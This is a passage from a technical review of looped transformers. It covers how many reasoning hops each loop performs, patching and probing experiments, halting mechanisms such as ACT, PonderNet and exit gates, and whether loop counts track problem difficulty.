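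These models have a four-layer block, without input injection or position codes. Some ran a fixed number of loops in training, while others ran a random number between two and eight. Whenever a model reached 95 per cent accuracy on unseen chains of the current length, training added chains one hop longer. A model with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, so it must have made more than one hop in some loops.

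To compare how far the models could extrapolate, the team trained them all on chains of up to 12 hops. With extra loops at test time, the six-loop model reached 14 hops, while the eight-loop model and the one with a random budget both reached 19. Without extra loops, the models did poorly on chains longer than 12 hops. Too many loops led to overthinking, which input injection did not fix. The results also depended on initializing the output weights of the attention and MLP parts to zero. With ordinary random initialization, five runs of a five-loop model differed widely in behavior.

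A separate experiment on two-hop chains shows why weight tying helps with stored facts. Some facts appeared in training only outside chains. The looped models eventually learned to chain these facts too, whereas an untied eight-layer transformer never did. In the untied model, the intermediate entity became decodable only around the seventh layer, which left too few layers to look up the second fact. In a looped model, the same facts are available in every loop.

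The looped model's method also changed during training. At first it answered its training questions correctly without a reliably decodable intermediate entity, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. The intermediate entity appeared later, along with correct answers to new questions.

### Two or three hops in one loop

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) used probes to examine the six-loop model released by Kohli and colleagues in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* They found the entities in the order of the chain, each at the position of the relation that leads to it. On ten-hop chains, the furthest entity they could find was usually at hop 1 after the first loop, then at hops 3, 5 and 8 after the next three.

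They then patched the state at the frontier, using a donor chain with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. They copied only the part of the state along the 199 directions (out of 768) that the probe uses to tell entities apart. As a control, they made changes of the same size along 199 random directions.

| Patch at the start of loop | Usual frontier | Donor's answer, entity directions | Donor's answer, random directions |
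|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 98.6% | 51.0% |
| 2 | Hop 1 | 97.2% | 15.7% |
| 3 | Hop 3 | 94.3% | 18.8% |
| 4 | Hop 5 or 6 | 79.1% | 9.9% |
| 5 | Hop 8 | 88.4% | 20.8% |

For patches in loops 2 to 4, the team also checked entities further along the chain one loop later. The next two entities matched the donor's chain in 81 to 98 per cent of cases, the third in 31 to 71 per cent, and the fourth hardly ever. One loop can therefore carry a change across two or three hops.

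As with the patches within a single cycle, the expected answer is the donor's own, but two further results suggest that these patches carried over the current entity. After patches in loops 1 to 4, the model almost never gave the donor's answer before loop 5, so the patch had probably not copied a finished answer. The team also used donors that had reached the same entity as the original run by a different route. The model still gave its original answer in more than 99.5 per cent of cases, which would be surprising if later loops started again from the donor's starting entity. However, the team made all of these patches on a single trained model.

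Early readout at the answer position would have missed most of this. Even in the models with random budgets, the output layer at that position predicted the starting entity, or an intermediate entity before the penultimate one, in at most 6.7 per cent of chains at any loop.

The number of hops per loop again depended on training. Massoli and colleagues trained new models with random budgets. After the models had learned 13-hop chains, each additional loop let them solve chains just under two hops longer on average. After they had learned 19-hop chains, each additional loop added two to three hops. This is consistent with the budget law that Zhang and colleagues found for shuffles, since the models covered more hops per loop when longer chains had to fit into the same range of loops.

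Even a single lookup can take several loops. Massoli and colleagues trained models with an 11-layer block on the biographies of invented people, then measured how much information about a fact, such as a birth city, a trained readout could recover after each loop:

$$M(t) = H_0 - \mathrm{CE}(t).$$

Here $H_0$ is the uncertainty of a blind guess, which is 7.64 bits for 200 possible cities, and $\mathrm{CE}(t)$ is the readout's average error in bits after loop $t$. The table gives the average number of loops the models took to reach 95 per cent of their final score.

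| Loop budget | 20,000 people | 50,000 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 loops | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 loops | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6.7 |

With twice the budget, the same lookup took almost twice as many loops. When the team instead scored the answer after every loop and gave each loop its own readout, nearly all the information was available after loop 1. The retrieval was therefore slow because of how the team had trained the models, not because the lookup required it.

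### One entity that stays put and one that moves

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) compares two looped transformers on knowledge graphs made of permutations. Both have a three-layer block and no position codes, and both were trained on chains of up to 11 hops, with supervision on the final answer. The matched model follows the recipe of Fan, Du and colleagues, in which the number of loops matches the length of the input. It uses input injection and gives its answer at an end marker. The sampled model follows Kohli and colleagues' recipe, with a random number of loops from two to eight and no input injection. The recipes differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters.

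The matched model keeps the current entity at the end marker. In each loop, attention from the marker moves one relation to the right, and the block replaces the current entity with the one that relation leads to. On 14-hop chains, early readout at the marker gave the correct entity after every loop tested.

The team tested this account by swapping entities and relations separately. To change the entity, they replaced the marker's state with its state from another chain at the same loop. To change the relation, they replaced the state at a relation's position with that position's state from a different loop of the same run.

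| Swap | Expected result | Within the trained range | At hop 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker's state from another chain | Next relation acts on the other chain's entity | 100% | 95.2% |
| Next relation's state from a later loop | Model skips that relation | 100% | 93.1% |
| Previous relation's state from the loop before | Model applies that relation again | 100% | 91.5% |

The first swap combines an entity from one run with a relation from another, which the patches between different cycles mostly failed to do. This is strong evidence that each loop performs one step in a model trained with about one loop per step.

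The other two swaps suggest that each relation's state records whether the model has already used that relation. Liang and colleagues averaged the difference between unused and used states at hops 5 to 11. At hop 14 of a longer chain, replacing the next relation's state with its own used state lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 9.4 per cent. Adding the averaged difference restored accuracy to 93.8 per cent, while a random change of the same size left it at 9.4. The model thus uses the same marker at a hop it never reached in training.

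In the sampled model, as in the one Massoli and colleagues examined, each entity appears at the position of the relation that leads to it, so the current entity's position changes as the frontier advances by roughly one or two positions per loop. Liang and colleagues took donor runs with the same relations but a different starting entity. From the loop in which the frontier reached position 5 until the end of the run, they replaced the state at that position with the donor's. On 14-hop chains, the next entity matched the donor's chain in 90.6 per cent of cases and the final answer in 73.4 per cent. When they replaced the state at position 12, beyond the trained range, the next entity matched in 56.3 per cent.

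### A readable entity that the model cannot use

A more revealing test of the sampled model moves an entity to a position where it does not belong. The team copied the state that held the second entity of a chain to position 5 for one loop, just after the frontier reached that position. If the model can use this entity, position 6 should then hold the entity that the sixth relation leads to from it. The next-hop score is the highest average probability that the output layer gives to that expected entity in any remaining loop.

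Researchers copied the state either from the loop in which the entity first became readable or from five loops later. Early readout of the later state still named the correct entity 96.9 per cent of the time, but the model could hardly use that state.

| State copied to position 5 | Next-hop score |
|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.650 |
| Five loops old | 0.038 |
| Five loops old, plus the average fresh-minus-old difference | 0.698 |
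| Fresh, minus the same difference | 0.031 |

Adding one direction, the same for every chain, made the old state usable again. The direction also worked at later positions, including some beyond the trained range, though less well further along the chain. Two other models showed the same pattern. In one of them, the old entity was readable in every case, but the next-hop score was only 0.050, and the added direction raised it to 0.935.

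The receiving position must also be in the right state. When Liang and colleagues reset position 6 to its state from before the first loop, the score for a fresh entity fell from 0.650 to 0.057, even though the relation was still perfectly readable there. Fresh and old states also differ in size and in other respects, so they do not claim to have isolated a single factor that explains the effect.

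This seriously complicates the use of probes to find steps. In Sesodia and colleagues' cycle models, probes could still find nodes that the walk had already passed, and such traces may play no further part in the computation. Patching can also miss real steps, because a patch can fail when the copied state is too old or arrives too early, even if it contains the right node.

### When later steps erase earlier ones

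Some tasks do not require a model to keep every intermediate state. One of Liang and colleagues' tasks updates a number $s$ with a list of multipliers:

$$s_k = (s_{k-1}\,x_k + 1) \bmod m,$$

where "mod $m$" means the remainder after division by $m$. Suppose that the last two multipliers are 10 and 5. The table follows three possible states through these steps, first with $m = 50$ and then with $m = 11$.

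| State | mod 50, after × 10 | mod 50, after × 5 | mod 11, after × 10 | mod 11, after × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 8 | 31 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 41 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Modulo 50, the first of these steps maps 3 and 8 to the same value, and after both steps every state has become 6. A model could therefore ignore everything before these two multipliers and still answer correctly. Modulo 11, the three states lead to three different answers, so the model has to distinguish them.

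Let $G_t$ be the combined effect of all the steps after step $t$. If $G_t(u) = G_t(v)$, the model can answer correctly without distinguishing state $u$ from state $v$. With a prime modulus, every multiplier except 0 keeps different states different. With a composite modulus, multipliers that share a factor with it merge states. When multipliers are drawn at random from 0 to 49 and the modulus is 50, the last 20 make the answer independent of everything before them about 94 per cent of the time. Beyond a certain length, adding steps to a problem modulo 50 therefore rarely makes it harder.

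This account of compressible tasks comes from *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026). Liang and Pan studied a non-looped transformer that computes six "thought" vectors before answering. For problems modulo 50, they could decode the intermediate states when there were two or three hops, but with four or more hops they could reliably decode only the last one or two states. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped, and the intermediate states became hard or impossible to decode.

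Liang and colleagues tested whether looped models generalised to longer inputs on tasks of both kinds. One task, finite-state composition, applies a series of arbitrary functions to one of 16 or 32 states. The table gives the number of configurations in which each model succeeded.

| Task | Matched model | Sampled model |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers, composite modulus | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Multipliers, prime modulus | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
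| Finite-state composition, half the functions bijective | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Finite-state composition, all functions bijective | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Knowledge graph, all relations bijective | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Composite moduli were clearly easier than prime ones. The size of the modulus can't explain this, because the matched model succeeded with 50 and failed with 19. But on finite-state composition, neither model's success depended on whether the functions were bijective or merged states. The sampled model succeeded with 8 functions and failed with 16 in both cases. Compressibility is therefore a poor general guide to which tasks a looped model will learn.

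It better explains which intermediate states appear. In the matched model, early readout found most of the expected states for arithmetic modulo 11, for the knowledge graph, and when all the functions were bijective. The model generalised to longer inputs for arithmetic modulo 50 and for a harder finite-state task with non-bijective functions, but the expected states were clear only near the end. The sampled model also answered some finite-state problems correctly even though many expected states were hard to decode.

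These comparisons rely on early readout, which may have missed some of the states. Patching an early state and checking the final answer would not easily settle whether it did, because if later steps merge two states, swapping one for the other leaves the answer unchanged even in a model that tracks both. One would have to check the effect a step or two after the patch, before the states merge.

### Why long chains fail

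Knowledge graphs made of permutations have no such shortcut, and both models eventually fail on them as chains get longer. For the sampled model, the table shows accuracy at whichever number of loops worked best.

| Hops in the chain | 11 | 19 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched model | 100% | 70.3% | 1.6% |
| Sampled model | 96.9% | 40.6% | 3.1% |

Liang and colleagues describe this decline with a survival formula. Let $h_k(n)$ be the chance that the first error occurs at hop $k$ of an input of length $n$, given that all earlier hops were right. The chance of getting all of the first $K$ hops right is then

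$$S_K(n) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(1 - h_k(n)\bigr).$$

If models rarely recover from an error, this is also roughly their accuracy on the final answer. Even a small constant error rate adds up, but it can't explain the matched model's collapse. If all its errors came after hop 11, at a constant rate that gave 70.3 per cent accuracy at 19 hops, its accuracy at 29 hops would still be about 45 per cent. The error rate per hop must therefore rise.

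On long chains, the matched model fails even at hops it can normally make. It solves 11-hop chains perfectly, but on 29-hop chains its first error came at about the eighth hop on average. To find the cause, the team ran the same chain twice, once with all 29 relations and once with only the first 19. They copied the end marker's state from the short run into the long one, just before the loop for the hop they were testing. This raised the long run's accuracy on hops 12 to 19 from 5.5 to 83.6 per cent, almost matching the short run.

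Attention runs only backwards, so the extra relations could not have disturbed the states of the first 19, which come before them, but they could disturb the marker, which can attend to the whole list. Zhang and colleagues had suspected similar interference in their prefix-sum models.

The matched model did not recover from its mistakes. In a new sample of 64 chains of 19 hops, it went wrong before the last hop on 21, and in none of these did it return to the right path and stay on it. At 29 hops, it went wrong on all 64 and recovered on none. In the sampled model, the entities became less distinct along the chain. On 29-hop chains, the average peak probability of the correct entity fell from 0.98 at hop 5 to 0.71 at hop 16. Extra loops did not fix this, and accuracy on 19-hop chains fell from 40.6 per cent with 15 loops to 23.4 per cent with 30.

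The survival formula predicts accuracy poorly on compressible tasks, where a model can make a mistake and still reach the correct answer. For example, if a model holds 8 instead of 3 just before a multiplication by 10 modulo 50, the next step gives the same result.

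## Whether loop counts track problem difficulty

If each loop carries out a step, problems with more steps should need more loops. Liang and colleagues' matched model can't be used to test this, because its designers gave it about one loop per relation whether or not it needed them. A fair test needs either a model that sets its own number of loops or a record of the loop at which each answer becomes correct.

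### Correct, settled and stopped

Three loop counts could rise with difficulty: the loop at which the answer becomes correct, the loop at which the hidden state settles, and the loop at which a stopping rule ends the run. These counts can differ. In the small road network, the distance to B is final after round 1, but a rule that ends the run when a round changes nothing can't do so before round 4.

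Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, compared the first two counts in a 30-million-parameter looped transformer trained with Kohli and colleagues' recipe on chains of stored facts. The table gives the median loop, over 340 new questions, at which the right answer first ranked highest at the output layer.

| Hops in the chain | 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
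| First correct loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Longer chains took more loops, at roughly two to three hops per loop. The answer appeared abruptly, in a single loop. In that loop, the gap between the scores of the top two answers typically changed by 6 to 8 points, while in most other loops it changed by less than one point.

The hidden state kept changing after the model had reached its answer. Its direction soon settled, but its norm kept growing, which hardly affects the output because the model rescales the state before decoding it. Stopping only when the raw state stopped changing would have kept the model looping long after its answer was final.

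These results need some caution because a coding agent built and ran the experiments for a single author, and the two training runs the paper compares share a random seed. However, the median loop counts match those of Kohli and colleagues' released model, and their paper had already reported that longer chains take more loops.

A model's state can settle even when its answer is bad, as in Labovich's sudoku models. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a language model trained with two loops and then run for more. Between the second and sixth loops, the change in the state's direction per loop fell by a factor of about seven, but the model's predictions got worse. When training used a random number of loops, settling became a usable sign that the output had stabilised.

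### How a model learns to stop

Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time (ACT) for recurrent networks in 2016. It adds a halting head, a small extra layer that takes the state after each loop and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The model adds up these numbers and stops when the total reaches a threshold just below 1. With outputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, it stops after the third loop. Its final state is an average of the three states, weighted 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The last weight is 0.3 rather than 0.5 so that the weights sum to 1. A penalty on the number of loops discourages unnecessary ones. The version of the Universal Transformer that learns when to stop uses ACT. *LT2* (2026) explains that two tokens in the same sequence can then stop at different loops.

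PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell introduced in 2021, interprets the head's output $\lambda_t$ as the chance of stopping at loop $t$ if the model is still running. The chance of stopping at exactly loop $t$ is therefore

$$p_t = \lambda_t \prod_{u<t} (1-\lambda_u),$$

and the last permitted loop receives whatever probability remains. With the same three outputs and a limit of four loops, this gives:

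| Loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping if still running | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of stopping at exactly this loop | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Running total | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

PonderNet draws the stopping loop at random from these probabilities, so it runs 2.4 loops on average. Many later models instead stop when the running total of the probabilities reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent, this token runs all four loops.

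In training, PonderNet scores the prediction after every loop, weighted by the probability of stopping there. It also pulls these stopping probabilities towards a prior, a fixed distribution that favours early loops. The loop at which the model stops therefore depends on the prior as well as the problem.

Ouro's exit gate is of the same kind, but its training has two stages. The designers first train the gate and the rest of the model together, with a prior that treats all four loops equally. They then freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to predict whether one more loop will reduce the error. Huginn has no trained gate. It compares its next-token predictions after successive loops and stops when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is small enough. Ouro's stopping rule therefore depends on expected improvement and Huginn's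 on how much its predictions change, and neither rule counts the steps of an algorithm.

### Early answers without a learned gate

In the first stage of training, a gate like Ouro's both learns when to stop and sets each loop's weight in the loss. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu and colleagues separated these two roles. They trained a four-layer block with up to six loops on arithmetic modulo 23, using expressions with up to ten operations. Some models had a learned gate. Others had a fixed prior, so each loop's weight in the loss did not vary between problems. One prior weighted all loops equally. Another put 30 per cent of the weight on loop 1, 30 per cent of the remainder on loop 2 (21 per cent of the total), and so on, with the last 17 per cent on loop 6.

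After training, the team added a simple rule to the fixed-prior models that stops the looping once the top answer's probability is high enough. The table shows the average number of loops the models needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Loop weights in training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | Confidence | 2.2 | 2.7 | never |
| Fixed, favouring early loops | Same number for every problem | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
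| Fixed, favouring early loops | Confidence | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Set by a linear gate, with a prior favouring early loops | The gate | 2.8 | never | never |

The fixed-prior models were sensitive to difficulty, although nothing in their training indicated which problems were hard. On this task, their uncertainty tracked difficulty much better than the movement of their hidden state did. With equal weights, the rank correlation between the number of operations and the model's uncertainty was 1.00, presumably across averages for each number of operations. The correlation with how far the hidden state moved per loop was only 0.35, and it varied widely between seeds. With early weights, the two correlations were 0.98 and 0.69.

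However, these models can't be performing one operation per loop. They average 1.5 loops, so they must finish most expressions in one or two, including many with several operations. On the same task and with the same architecture, shifting the training weight towards early loops also cut the average number of loops needed for 95 per cent accuracy from 2.2 to 1.4. The loop at which an answer becomes right depends on how training weights the loops, much as the frontier's speed depends on the loop budget.

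A learned gate is unnecessary here, and Popescu and colleagues also investigated why the gated models did worse. They froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on a fixed-prior model but didn't improve a model trained jointly with its gate, so the problem was mostly in the hidden states that joint training had produced. Even after all six loops, one gated model was right only 76 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for a fixed-prior model. Jointly trained gates still tended to exit later on harder problems. A stopping rule can therefore track difficulty even if the extra loops don't lead to the right answer.

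In Ouro, the learned gate and the simple rules perform about equally well. Across two model sizes and six benchmarks, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of twelve comparisons, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Many of the differences in accuracy were well under a point. At both sizes, the gate used slightly fewer loops on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of science questions, than on ARC-Easy. But the team chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, so this difference in loop counts is weak evidence against a link with difficulty.

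### Predicted loops and actual loops

Papers on halting often report the average number of loops per token. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) found that this average can be far from the number of loops the model runs. Wu, Heo and Tan trained looped language models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a limit of eight loops. These are the results at 370 million parameters:

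| What training scored | Average the head predicts | Loops a token runs | Loops a batch of 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixture of the states from all loops | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Every loop, with a strong prior | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The heads in the first row ran nearly all eight loops because, as in the four-loop example, the rule stopped only when the probability added up to 90 per cent, and more than 10 per cent was usually left for the last loop. This happened at all four model sizes. Lowering the threshold did not help, because training had scored only a mixture of states, so the models had not learned to use any single state on its own. Even after all eight loops, reading just the last state raised these models' prediction error on text by about 0.2 bits per byte, which is nearly as large as the difference between the smallest and largest models.

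Scoring every loop solved this problem, but tokens stopped early only when the prior was strong. With a weak prior, they ran more than six loops even when the rule stopped each token after using just 5 per cent of its probability. The number of loops per token therefore reflects the penalty at least as much as the text.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the halting heads helped by comparing them with a model that has none. That model was trained with random numbers of loops and then ran the same number for every token. At about three loops, the model with a head was better by about 0.02 bits per byte. When the team shuffled the loop counts randomly among tokens, the 140-million-parameter model lost about two-fifths of this advantage. This is direct evidence that the head gives more loops to tokens that benefit from them, although the effect is only 0.008 bits per byte.

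Most of the lead also disappears when a server generates many sequences together, because each pass must continue until its last token stops. For batches of 32 sequences, the model without a head was at most 0.003 bits per byte worse when it ran as many loops as the batch. Individual tokens in the larger Ouro model skip about 10 per cent of their loops, but a pass over 32 tokens skips only about 1 per cent.

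No head could have gained much on this text, because a 140-million-parameter model trained with three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained with eight. If most tokens benefit little from the later loops, ordinary text is poorly suited to finding a relation between loops and steps.

### Puzzles and word problems

Loop counts track difficulty more clearly on puzzles. The model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* loops until its state has nearly stopped changing, without a halting head. On sudoku, the number of loops rose with the number of empty cells. On the $A_5$ and $S_5$ shuffle tasks, it rose with the length of the sequence. After training on sequences of 32 shuffles, the model was still about 98 to 99 per cent accurate on sequences of 128.

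An ACT head was less reliable on these tasks. The team tested one on TRM, a small looped model for puzzles, after adding a convolution layer that suits the shuffle tasks. With 128 $A_5$ shuffles, stopping when the head signalled lowered accuracy from 91 to 65 per cent. On $S_5$, accuracy stayed high, but the model learned to vary the number of loops with only a few seeds.

But the loop at which the state settles is only a rough measure of how much work a puzzle needs. On sudoku, most of the gain in accuracy came before half of the puzzles had settled. The count also depends on the solver's settings. If the state stops getting closer to a fixed point, the solver shrinks its updates, and how quickly it shrinks them affects both the number of loops and the accuracy. On the shuffle tasks, the number of loops grew faster than pairwise combination would require, which could reflect either a serial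 frontier or slow convergence.

On mathematical word problems, the relation between loop count and difficulty almost disappears. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) froze a pretrained language model with 1.7 billion parameters and looped three of its middle layers. They added a memory of earlier loops and a halting head. For each training example, they recorded whether more loops would reduce the error, and trained the head to predict this. They also required at least two loops, because the head alone mostly stopped after one.

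On 2,400 problems from the MathQA test set, the model averaged 2.04 loops and answered 56.9 per cent correctly, compared with 54.7 per cent when it ran two loops on every problem. The head stopped at the two-loop minimum on 97.3 per cent of problems. On the remaining 65 or so, the extra loops corrected 56 wrong answers and made 3 correct answers wrong. The head was therefore good at finding the few problems that benefit from more loops.

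Wang and colleagues call a problem hard if the model gets it wrong after one loop. Hard problems received only 0.06 more loops on average than easy ones. With a threshold that allowed more loops, the gap grew to 0.6, though two loops remained the most common choice for both groups. Because this definition of difficulty does not measure the number of steps in a solution, even the larger gap does not show that problems with longer solutions get more loops. Accuracy fell to 53.6 per cent when every problem ran for eight loops, and to 47.5 per cent with sixteen.

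ACT and PonderNet heads on the same model stopped after one loop on every problem. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the pressure to stop early, which outweighs the gain from more loops when few problems benefit from them. They do not claim that this result applies to either method when it is trained together with the whole model.

### Why slow convergence gives the same correlation

Even a strong correlation between loops and difficulty would not establish step alignment. Suppose a model refines its whole answer in every loop, removing a fixed share of the remaining error, and stops when less than 1 per cent is left. A problem on which it converges more slowly takes more loops:

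| Error removed per loop | 80% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops until less than 1% remains | 3 | 7 | 44 |

If this model converges more slowly on sudokus with more empty cells, it will spend more loops on them, even though no loop fills in a particular cell or completes any other recognisable step. Conversely, a stepwise model can use the same number of loops for problems of different lengths. In Lam-Muir's model, chains of three, four and five hops all took two loops, as expected if a loop can complete several hops.

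A better test predicts the number of loops in advance. The serial frontier in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* makes this possible, because each model solves a nearly constant number of positions per loop. Dividing the input's length by this speed gives the number of loops needed. For example, a model that solves two positions per loop should finish 48 positions in 24 loops. The same calculation can be used as a stopping rule without a gate, since it requires only the input's length and that model's speed, measured beforehand.

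The reported accuracies give the rule mixed support. The small $S_4$ models with a logarithmic budget solve about two positions per loop, so the rule gives 16 loops for 32 shuffles, and accuracy did peak at 16. For 64 shuffles, the rule gives 32 loops, but accuracy peaked at 66 per cent with 24 loops and fell to 60 per cent by 32. The frontier had started to break down before it reached the end. Models that learned addition modulo 60 solved positions at a similar speed, so the rule gives about 15 loops for 32 numbers. Stopping there would have avoided the fall in accuracy from 74 per cent at 16 loops to 12 per cent at 32, but stopping at eight loops would have worked just as well.

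The rule can fail in these ways because it predicts a specific number of loops, which a correlation with difficulty does not. It also requires a task with a known number of steps, and a word problem has no agreed number to divide by the model's speed.

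## What each loop does in pretrained language models

Researchers who study looped language models have no agreed number of steps to test against, so they mostly record what happens in each loop. Blayney and colleagues did this for four models.

| Model | Layers in prelude, block, coda | Typical loops in training | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes |
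| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes |

Retrofitted Llama began as an ordinary one-billion-parameter model and became a looped one through further training. Parcae was trained from scratch and designed to stay stable over many loops.

In the main experiments, the models read 256 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each followed by its worked solution. The solution already spells out the intermediate results, so a model reading it has little need to compute a chain of them in its hidden state. These experiments can reveal how a looped model normally processes text, but they are a poor place to look for the steps of a calculation. (Attention behaved similarly on HellaSwag, a set of everyday passages to complete.)

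### Fixed points that form a cycle

To find out whether the hidden state settles, the team ran each model for 128 loops and used the last state as an approximate fixed point. For each layer $l$ in the block, they measured how far the state after loop $r$ was from that endpoint:

$$\lVert h_{l,r} - h_{l,128} \rVert_2.$$

The distance shrank quickly in Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae. In Ouro, the state kept drifting.

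When a model settles, each layer can settle at a different state. For example, suppose a block has two layers, one that adds 3 to a number and one that halves it. Starting from 0, the number at the end of each loop is 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on, approaching 3. The number between the two layers is 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. Eventually the state alternates between 3 and 6 within each loop, but a full loop leaves it unchanged. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point, and they prove that whenever a block reaches a fixed point, every layer inside it has one too.

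Attention has to settle along with the state. If $A_{l,r}$ is the attention pattern of layer $l$ in loop $r$, and $X_{l,r}$ is the input to that attention, then

$$\lVert A_{l,r} - A_{l,r-1} \rVert \le c_l\, \lVert X_{l,r} - X_{l,r-1} \rVert,$$

where $c_l$ depends on the layer's weights and on how large its inputs can get. In runs of eight loops, each layer's attention pattern was indeed most similar to the same layer's pattern in other loops. For the three models that settle quickly, this adds little to what the distances already show, since the inequality guarantees it. It is more informative for Ouro, whose attention patterns were also similar from loop to loop even though its state never came to rest.

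A head that follows a chain of pointers has to read a different position in each loop. The similarity between loops makes it unlikely that many heads do this, but the measurements average over all the heads in a layer, so one or two could easily go unnoticed.

### The same stages in every loop

Blayney and colleagues also asked whether each loop goes through the stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once. Their main measure is the mixing score, which describes how widely a layer spreads its attention. For each position $i$, it divides the entropy of the attention weights by $\log i$, the highest entropy possible when a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. It then averages the results over all positions except the first. For position 4, some possible patterns score as follows:

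| Weights on positions 1, 2, 3, 4 | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |

In an ordinary transformer, the score rises and falls with depth in a characteristic pattern. In the looped models, every loop showed a similar pattern. The team compared each loop's pattern with an ordinary model's by treating the prelude, that loop and the coda as one sequence of layers.

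| Looped model | Compared with | Layers inside the loop | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 6 of 14 | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one loop | 6 of 18 | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 24 of 24 | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | 4 of 8 | −0.24 |

The two high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because most of the layers they cover lie outside the loop, and Retrofitted Llama's layers came from the model it is compared with. Its looped block repeats only the middle stages, while the prelude and coda handle the beginning and the end. The evidence that a single loop repeats the whole sequence of stages therefore comes mainly from Ouro, where the correlation was 0.64 in the first loop and lower on average over all four.

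Huginn's mixing profile doesn't resemble the ordinary model's at all. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to Huginn's repeated normalisation of the hidden state, which prevents a few entries from growing very large. In ordinary transformers, such entries seem to drive the changes in mixing. When the team removed the source of these entries from Retrofitted Llama, its profile also stopped resembling the ordinary model's.

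Early readout gives clearer evidence that Ouro starts over in each loop. On the ARC-Easy science questions, readout accuracy in the later loops fell after the first layers and then recovered towards the end of each loop. The early layers apparently turn a state that is ready for prediction back into one suited to further processing. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes a matching pattern on the harder ARC-Challenge questions, where the similarity between Ouro's current state and its final one dropped sharply after each loop boundary and then rose again.

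During training, Ouro was scored on its prediction after every loop, which could explain why the stages repeat. To check this, Blayney and colleagues trained small models with four loops and scored only the final output. The stages still recurred in each loop, although results from such small models are limited evidence about larger ones.

The repeated unit can be shorter than a loop. Ouro's developers built the 48-layer block of the 2.6-billion-parameter model by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller one, and each half of the larger block resembles a complete Llama profile, so one loop contains two cycles. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl et al., 2026) reports related patterns in looped models and in models that grow deeper during training by copying layers. The weights of copied layers can diverge as training continues, so exact weight tying does not seem necessary for this kind of repetition.

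An ordinary transformer goes through its stages once and makes a complete prediction. If one of Ouro's loops resembles that whole pass, the simpler interpretation is that each loop produces another complete draft of the prediction. The repeated stages don't rule out one step of an algorithm per loop, however, since a model could use each cycle to advance by one node.

The mixing score can't settle the matter, because it measures how widely a head spreads its attention, not where that attention goes. A head that reads only node 3's arrow in one loop and only node 7's in the next scores 0 both times. The refinement account, in which the loops produce successive drafts, also has a difficulty, because the team saw no meaningful fall in the uncertainty of the models' early readouts from one loop to the next.

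### Orbits, sliders and smaller updates

Geiping and colleagues showed that the states of some tokens in Huginn do not settle at a fixed point. Some move in orbits, while others, which they called sliders, drift steadily in one direction. They suggested that the model might use orbits for arithmetic and sliders to count loops.

Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test questions over 128 loops to see how common these trajectories are. Only about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14 per cent when the problem followed a long description of Huginn's persona, the prompt Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. The figures depend on thresholds the team chose by eye, but orbits and sliders remained rare under other settings.

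Unsettled tokens are clearly too rare to reflect Huginn's usual way of processing text. They could still matter on particular problems, because a calculation may depend on a single token. With the persona prompt, 2.8 per cent of problems contained at least one unsettled token. But an orbit that continues for 128 loops is at best weak evidence of an algorithm that advances towards an answer. On the problem with the largest orbit, the layers also kept nearly the same mixing profile from loop to loop.

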